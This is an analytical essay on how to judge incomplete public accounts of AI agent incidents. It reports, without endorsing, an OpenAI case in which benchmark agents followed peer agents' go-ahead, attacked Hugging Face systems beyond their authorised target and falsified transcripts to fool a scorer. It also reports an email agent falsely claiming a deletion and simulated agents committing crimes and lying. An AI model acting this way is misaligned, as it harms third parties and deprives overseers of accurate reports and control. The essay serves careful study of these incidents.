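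But an impossible task was not enough to produce the behaviour. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had a task that no OpenAI model had solved, more than three times the number that used the message board. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues note that some had budgets large enough to run for days. An agent with a smaller budget may have used it up before finding the board.

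### The missing prompt

OpenAI has published thousands of words about what its agents did, but it has not published the prompt it gave them. Forlini pointed out the omission the day the report came out, and OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment on it.

Other documents only partly fill the gap. Wang and colleagues write that nearly all the agents in their experiments received the same user prompt, which briefly described the environment and the objective, but they don't print it. Penligent, a security company, notes that the benchmark's task templates are public but the complete prompt from the incident is not. Companies can change those templates, so the templates show what an agent normally receives but not what OpenAI's agents received.

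The outside investigators agreed with OpenAI to report what the prompts were, and they did so in a paraphrase. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the intended flaw, and included a claim that it would fail with any other approach.

That paraphrase fits two very different prompts. One might be "Attack only the target server, and do not touch any other system". An agent that attacked Hugging Face after reading this would have broken an express prohibition. The other might be "Solutions that use a different flaw will receive no credit". In that case, the agent would have ignored a marking rule and attacked a third party that its instructions did not mention. One agent reasoned that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which suggests that the prompt named a permitted target. But a capable agent could also have inferred this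 limit from a prompt that did not mention other systems. If the prompt did contain a ban, publishing it would strengthen the case that the models were misaligned.

Wijk and colleagues trace the agents' preoccupation with the scorer to the ExploitGym paper, but the prompt's wording might also explain it. By their paraphrase, the instructions warned that other approaches would fail, although OpenAI's scorer could not detect them. The prompt may therefore have given the agents part of their motive. It would matter a great deal whether the prompt mentioned a review of transcripts, urged agents to keep trying, as AISI's did, or allowed them to report that a task was impossible.

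OpenAI's follow-up test shows how much a model's behaviour could depend on the text and software around it. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's ordinary scaffolding and system prompt, neither of which the agents in the incident had. Most accounts lack a control condition like this, but this one changes two things at once. If a few sentences in the system prompt caused most of the drop, the incident is weaker evidence of how the models behave under ordinary instructions. If the scaffolding caused it, for example by ending runs sooner, the same models might compromise infrastructure again if given more time. OpenAI's summary also omits the underlying rates, and a fall from 50% to 0.5% would mean something very different in practice from a fall from 1% to 0.01%.

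Misuse seems an unlikely reason for withholding the prompt, because the templates are public and AISI printed the prompt from its own hacking exercise. OpenAI may have a commercial reason, since its version could reveal something about how it runs tests. If so, it could say that in one sentence and still publish the lines about scope, scoring and giving up.

Even the full prompt would not contain everything the agents were told. Once they reached the message board, they received requests and assignments from other agents and may have treated these as instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. The agents came up with the attack while pursuing the goal OpenAI gave them, which was to pass the test, but many individual agents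 got the idea from their peers. Wijk and colleagues print dozens of the messages, so this part of the agents' input is much better documented than the part OpenAI wrote.

### The terms of the outside review

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR evaluates AI models and grew out of the ARC team that ran the TaskRabbit test. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe in general the scope and terms of their work, so readers can see what the review could and could not establish.

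| Term | What applied | What it means for readers |
|---|---|---|
| Period | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July | No outside account of the first message boards in May, or of the break-in at OpenAI up to 19 July |
| Questions | Seven, agreed jointly; OpenAI asked for the one about whether the benchmark contributed | No findings on how training produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a pattern, or how well OpenAI responded |
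| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files | Good evidence of what the agents did and wrote |
| Quotation | Thirty raw excerpts of reasoning | Paraphrase for the rest |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Readers depend on the investigators to say whether the cuts mattered |
| Main model | No access | No reruns with different instructions |
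| Money | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 | A benefit from the company under review, spent on analysing its records |

The records OpenAI supplied had a large effect on the findings. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more that its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators checked this set for gaps by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

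OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their records. They discovered only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. If the review had ended after the two days planned, the public report would have lacked one of its most important findings. Anyone describing an outside review should therefore state who selected the records and how the reviewers checked for missing ones.

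The report opens with a redaction statement, in which the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. This is useful because readers learn how someone who saw the missing material judged it. One marked cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which readers would need to know to work out where the behaviour came from.

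The statement covers only what was important to the investigators' conclusions, and a reader may have other questions. The report does not mark the prompt as redacted. The investigators presumably saw it in their unredacted transcripts. They may have chosen to paraphrase it, or OpenAI may have cut the wording and the investigators may have thought the omission unimportant. A reader who wants to know whether the agents broke an express ban can't tell which happened.

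The lack of access to the main model is harder to make up for. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That is easy to defend, because the model had just broken into another company's systems, but it meant that the investigators could not rerun the agents with a different prompt. Anthropic and AISI learned most about their own incidents from such reruns. OpenAI's 100-fold comparison is not a substitute, because OpenAI's summary does not identify the tested model. A few supervised reruns on an isolated computer might have kept the model contained while letting the investigators test it.

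### How independent was it?

A critic can make a strong case against calling this review independent. OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the period, selected the first records, limited the quotations and could remove text. It also commented on drafts, including their emphasis and tone. OpenAI's own report drew on the investigation, but the investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

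The critic's best evidence is a footnote in which Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR also depends on good relationships with the companies it studies. Readers should bear both points in mind when the report praises OpenAI's openness or calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

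They defend the report by saying that they stand by its substantive conclusions, and that OpenAI gave them more data when they asked and answered their questions readily. They could add that the report contains findings no company would enjoy publishing. For example, they found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried. Without their work, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked.

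The defence is convincing for the events, since the investigators explain their methods, print many of the original messages and list their errors. It is weaker for emphasis and omissions, where some influence is conceded in the footnote. The report can't support any conclusion about whether OpenAI responded well to the early warnings, because that was outside its scope. OpenAI is therefore the main source on its own mistakes. Writers who mention an "independent investigation" should state in the same sentence what was investigated.

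Aviation avoids part of this problem because American airlines don't decide whether the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash. The board's investigators therefore have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### What the law requires

Laws in the European Union and California require companies to report some AI incidents, but to officials and not to the public.

| Rule | What companies must report | Who receives it | Deadline |
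|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as some hiring tools, once the rules for those systems apply | The national market surveillance authority | Normally 15 days, and less for deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
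| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU's code is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it, and companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. Under the code, an incident report should cover the chain of events, the model involved and the causes, including the inputs that contributed and any safeguards that failed. A prompt that a company keeps from the public could therefore still reach the AI Office. The code does not require companies to publish these reports, and the Act binds officials to confidentiality.

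California requires much less. A report under SB 53 must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally, but it need not include the prompt. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports, and the public will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

SB 53 has a useful rule about redaction, though it covers the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers must publish, not their incident reports. A developer may remove trade secrets or material that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. This is close to the division that Ezell and colleagues recommend, and a company could voluntarily follow the same rule when it publishes an account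 of an incident.

Whether the Hugging Face attack met these legal definitions is debatable. Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and no public account of the attack describes any. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour, and requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion may not apply. The agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, but the developer first judges whether that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

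The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches looks like a closer fit. But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and lawyers could dispute how its duties apply to a research model that OpenAI never released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, was already on the market. If OpenAI did file a report under either law, neither required anyone to publish it.

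## Judging a public claim from an incomplete account

Confidential reports to officials don't help someone who is reading a headline. Most people have to judge claims about AI agents from accounts with gaps in them, and they can do so in four steps:

1. Find the first-hand account.
2. Write down exactly what it claims.
3. Go through a checklist of what it should disclose, and mark what is missing.
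4. State the strongest conclusion that the disclosed items support.

### Finding the claim

A first-hand account comes from someone who ran the agent, suffered the harm or examined the records. Retellings can lose the facts that matter most. *Agents of Chaos*, published in early 2026, describes a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and could run commands. Boran (2026) complains in *AI agents aren’t going rogue, they’re just bad at following instructions* that people on social media turned the results into a story of strategic sabotage.

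In one case she describes, someone other than the agent's owner asked the agent to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no proper tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email set-up and claimed the message was gone, though it was still on the server. Calling this "sabotage" leaves out that a person asked for the deletion and that the agent lacked the right tool. Boran's headline doesn't quite fit this case either, because the agent did follow an instruction, though from the wrong person.

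The next step is to copy out the claim and note which assertions it contains: that the act happened, that nobody asked for it, that the end itself was harmful, that the agent knew what it was doing, or that the agent hid the act. The breadth of the claim should be noted too. "This agent wiped its email set-up" needs much less evidence than "AI agents sabotage people", and a news story can move from one to the other within a few paragraphs.

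### The checklist

Mark each item as disclosed, withheld with a reason, or not mentioned.

| Item | What the account should give | What not to conclude while it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The exact text that bore on the act, including prompts, memory and documents | That nobody asked for the act |
| Human steps | Who chose the target and the method, and what people typed, approved or refused | That the agent acted without people |
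| Tools and permissions | What the agent could reach, what it was allowed to do there, and who supplied the accounts | That it escaped or broke in |
| Scaffolding | The software, its rules for retrying and stopping, and anything it cut from the input | That the agent was determined to go on |
| Safeguards | Which were on, off or absent, compared with ordinary use | That the public product would do the same |
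| Runs and controls | Runs attempted, runs with the behaviour, how the writer chose the example, and any comparison | That the model tends to do this |
| Reasoning record | Whether the text is raw, summarised or paraphrased, and who selected it | That the agent knew or intended something |
| Redactions | What is missing, who removed it and why | That the account is complete |

This unofficial checklist combines the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend with items whose absence has misled readers in real cases. No standards body appears to have adopted a checklist for public accounts of agent behaviour. The nearest equivalents are the EU and Californian rules on reporting incidents to officials, and a voluntary format for benchmark results whose designers aren't sure anyone will use it.

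Accounts often disclose only part of an item, and marking each part separately is better than arguing over partial credit. For the Hugging Face attack, a reader could mark the rule about using the intended flaw as disclosed in paraphrase, and the wording of the prompt as not mentioned. A good reason for withholding information counts in the writer's favour, but the information is still missing.

Not every claim needs all eight items. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few confirmed cases may be enough for a safety finding, such as that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. But to decide whether an agent cheated on a task, a reader needs the full instructions and constraints, because they determine what counts as cheating.

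A reader can reach a conclusion by filling in each important gap twice, once with the most innocent plausible answer and once with the most damaging one. Claims that hold in both cases are safe to write. In the first six days of the matplotlib affair, the missing instructions could have been an order to attack Scott Shambaugh or only a request to fix bugs. In both cases, an online account presented as an AI agent's had published an attack on a volunteer who rejected its code. The claim that the agent decided to retaliate holds only if the instructions were to fix bugs.

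### A shorter minimum for posts and news stories

Few people will fill in eight rows before posting about their own agent. They can cover the essentials with:

- the product, the model and the date;
- the conversation from its first message, as a share link if the product offers one;
- any custom instructions, personality file or saved memory;
- the result of the action, checked outside the chat, if the agent claims to have done something;
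- the number of times they tried before it happened.

The fourth item would have caught the email agent's mistake, because the message was still there.

A news story should link to the first-hand account and make clear whether the people and systems were real. It should give the relevant instruction to the agent in the same sentence as the agent's act, and identify who supplied the harmful method. It should also include the number of runs and mention anything important that the reporter asked for but didn't get.

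An account can describe a test's set-up briefly. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) does so for one test in three lines. The agents had 40 hacking challenges to solve in a container, an isolated software environment, with a command line and Python. They knew that the tasks were about cybersecurity but had not been explicitly told that this was an evaluation.

### What published research leaves out

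Gaps are common even in papers meant to explain a method. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) starts from two reports that gave nominally the same model scores about ten points apart on the same benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which to cite. The scaffolding differed between the reports, and one version had since changed.

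They then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight about agents and four about older tests without tools. One auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed the benchmark's version, the scaffolding and environment, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The older tests had no scaffolding to score.

The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the agents or fully specified the environment. The scaffolding item is one of the better-scoring items, and without it the agent average would be slightly lower, at 0.36, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi think it drags the average down.

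This was a pilot audit of benchmark papers, not incident reports, and a second auditor might well have scored several borderline cases differently. Still, every zero came from an omission, and the audit found no false statements, which is useful to know when judging either kind of document. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the scaffolding should record these details automatically after each run, since reviewers can't easily spot omissions. They also stress that full disclosure would not make a result correct.

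Kirgis and colleagues argue for also examining the logs, because most agent benchmarks report only whether the agent passed. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project. An agent that considers deceiving its testers and then answers honestly gets the same mark as one that never considered it. When the researchers examined logs from a benchmark of airline customer service, they found that the benchmark had understated by nearly 50% how consistently agents succeeded, because of faulty and ambiguous tasks.

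A log may not be enough to judge a claim about an agent's behaviour. The benchmark, the scaffolding and the model's provider may each supply part of the agent's input, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. A reader who gets a log should ask whether it includes the input from all three.

### Two collections of incidents

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for scheming outside the laboratory. The researchers collected 3.4 million posts from X, dated between October 2025 and March 2026, that mentioned AI misbehaviour or alarm and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model, which they had told to let doubtful posts through, reduced these to 183,420. The study's summary calls them transcripts, but they are posts that passed a first filter.

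Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and the researchers merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents. About three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, a grade that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. One scored 8 and none scored 9.

Two of the scoring rules are directly relevant to autonomy. Behaviour that the user deliberately engineered scores 0, unless the AI went beyond what the prompt set up. Behaviour in a laboratory test scores at most 5 unless it is exceptional, and the researchers left tests out of the 698.

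The rule about engineered behaviour works only if the scorer can see that the user engineered it. A screenshot can leave out earlier messages in which the user asked the AI to play a traitor. A share link contains a much longer stretch of the conversation, and the researchers consider it impossible to fake. An ambiguous partial screenshot should score only 3, but a partial screenshot can still score 5 if innocent explanations seem less likely, even though the missing messages may contain one. On 52 sample posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but the reviewers saw the same screenshots, so they couldn't see the missing messages either. The study can't simply exclude screenshots, because they are often the only public evidence of what a coding agent did.

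The number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so growing public interest is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents might explain it. If people were running five times as many agents by March, the number of incidents per agent would not have risen.

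The total also includes a few apparent duplicates. The researchers counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although they describe one as a round-up and two as later reports of events already on the list. This hardly affects the total, but it shows how hard it is to count incidents from posts.

The attack on Shambaugh was the incident that scored 8. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agent acted outside its system prompt and its owner's intentions. Their claim is too confident because it relies on the anonymous owner's unverified account.

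METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, is smaller and more selective. It lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from agents that stayed within the task's bounds to those that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down.

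Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. Other agents might still tamper with their records, as some in the Hugging Face attack did when they falsified parts of their transcripts.

Readers can't use the catalogue to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR selected 18 cases from its own tests as the most interesting of a much larger number of cheating attempts. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of the 24 public cases, probably because of how much Anthropic publishes. That share isn't evidence that its models misbehave more than others.

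METR excludes tests designed to elicit misbehaviour but includes misbehaviour that turned up while it was testing something else. This seems better than excluding every test. AISI's hacking exercise, in which an agent deceived real people, would qualify under METR's rule but would not be among the Centre's 698 incidents.

Separate scales are also easier to interpret than the Centre's single score, which combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the act. METR warns that public documents often contain very little about an incident, which makes the incident hard to grade. It is best to complete the checklist before using either system, because a precise score can hide the fact that the account left out the prompt.

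### Agents left unsupervised in a simulation

On 21 November 2026 the website Sciencing published *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026), a story that suits the checklist well. Yetman wrote that unsupervised AI agents "lie, cheat, and break rules to achieve their goals". The company Emergence AI had run five simulated worlds for 15 days and, according to the story, had asked the agents to gather a limited supply of energy without theft, violence, arson, deception or hoarding.

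Agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. Those on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 and survived. Agents on GPT-5-mini committed two but died within a week, and those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived with no recorded violence. A fifth world mixed the models. Yetman suggested that commercial models might also be prone to defy other limits, such as those on pornography or helping users break the law.

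The story covers some of the checklist. It names the models, paraphrases the goal and the bans, and makes clear that the worlds were simulated. It leaves out the agents' assigned personalities, the rewards, the wording of the tools and the number of runs. With only the article, a careful reader could write:

*In a simulation, agents running on several AI models committed acts that the researchers say they had forbidden. The numbers differed greatly between models. The article does not show whether the set-up also encouraged these acts.*

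This verdict doesn't cover lying, because the article's figures include only crimes. It also doesn't cover pornography or users who break the law, which the simulation didn't test.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the story, discloses much more. It prints the prompt template, the agents' roles and the descriptions of the harmful tools.

| Item | Yetman's article | The study by Akkil and colleagues |
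|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Goal and bans in paraphrase | Prompt template and roles printed |
| Human steps | "Without supervision", with no detail | Set-up described; any steps during the runs not mentioned |
| Tools and permissions | Voting described; harmful tools not mentioned | Tools for punching, theft and arson, with their descriptions |
| Scaffolding | Live weather and news | Memory, energy and turns described |
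| Safeguards | Not mentioned | Model providers' filters not mentioned |
| Runs and controls | One result per world; number of runs not mentioned | "Several" runs, one reported; same prompts for each model |
| Reasoning record | Not mentioned | Logs of actions, including diaries |
| Redactions | Not mentioned, but the article links to the study | Logs anonymised |

The prompts both encouraged and forbade violence. Each agent had to maintain its level of "Influence", which it could do by writing good blog posts, getting proposals accepted, or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions". The examples included punching and intimidation, but the next sentence of the prompt called physical violence criminal. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme criminal act, to be used only if the agent's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One agent, Anchor,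 had the role of a mediator who would "manufacture productive conflict", partly through physical confrontations. The prompts told all the agents, in capitals, that they would die if their energy reached zero.

Akkil and colleagues explain that they included the harmful tools to create moral dilemmas. That is a reasonable purpose for an experiment, but the set-up suggested the harmful method, as it did in the case of the newsletter agent that found its editor's password.

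Yetman's list of five bans matches the main text of the study, but the printed prompts and tool descriptions forbid only violence, theft and arson. An agent that lied or hoarded therefore broke no rule in the printed text. Yetman was right that agents lied. The researchers checked the agents' statements against records of their credits and confirmed 18 false claims of poverty in the Claude world, which had no crimes but more confirmed lies than any other world. These 18 came from only a handful of episodes, because a lie told to five agents counted five times.

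Other evidence in the study strengthens the claim. Ten Claude agents had the same prompts, tools and roles, including Anchor's, and committed no crimes in the reported run, so the prompts alone can't explain what happened in the Grok and Gemini worlds. But the researchers changed only the model, so the study can't show how many fewer crimes there would have been without the line about social dominance.

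The crime counts also need careful reading. In the mixed world, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations in the study's breakdown, so the total mostly reflects those two agents rather than the group. Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives 352 crimes for the same world. The company says it isn't making causal claims about the models.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the simulation with a newer Grok model and a larger reward for crime. Anchor committed 86% to 90% of the crimes in two studies. They also found that the deaths in the original logs appear to have come from lack of energy, not from crime. A Gemini agent with Anchor's role committed only three violations in the original mixed world, so the role didn't have the same effect everywhere.

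With the study in hand, the verdict becomes:

*In a simulation that supplied tools for violence, theft and arson, and both rewarded and forbade physical aggression, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash committed hundreds of simulated crimes. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompts, committed none in the reported run, though some of them lied about their resources.*

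This still does not support the suggestion about commercial models in general. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models instead of each company's best, and ran them in March and April.

By November the story had been retold several times. Fortune (2026) covered the simulation in May, and the OECD's AI incident monitor lists it under the title *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026). According to the AI-generated summary there, both Claude and Gemini "maintained order". This gets one of the study's main results backwards, because the Gemini agents committed more crimes than any other group.

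### The opposite mistakes

A few cases like this don't show that every missing prompt contained an order. A missing prompt is evidence of an order only if writers who gave one are more likely to leave the prompt out than writers who didn't. The benchmark audit suggests that writers commonly leave prompts out even when they have nothing to hide. Some missing prompts would make the agent look worse if published, as OpenAI's would if it expressly banned attacks on other systems.

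Until the writer publishes the prompt, readers can accurately say that the account does not show who chose the method. The claim that someone must have told the agent to use it needs separate evidence. A writer's refusal to answer a direct question can be grounds for more suspicion, especially if the writer doesn't explain the refusal, but readers still don't know what the prompt said.

It is also a mistake to dismiss a result because the test was permissive. Crash tests are good evidence of what happens when a car hits a wall, though not of how often cars do. Similarly, a test with the safeguards off can show what an agent will do without them. Companies sometimes run agents without safeguards internally, and a user can unintentionally recreate a high-pressure prompt by telling a sales agent to close the deal whatever it takes.

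The conclusion should therefore include the conditions. "Gemini agents are violent" leaves out the simulation's rewards, but "the researchers told them to be violent" omits the bans and the ten Claude agents that committed no crimes under the same instructions. A company that plans to reward its agents for dominating a negotiation has good reason to take the result seriously and to test its own model with its own prompt.
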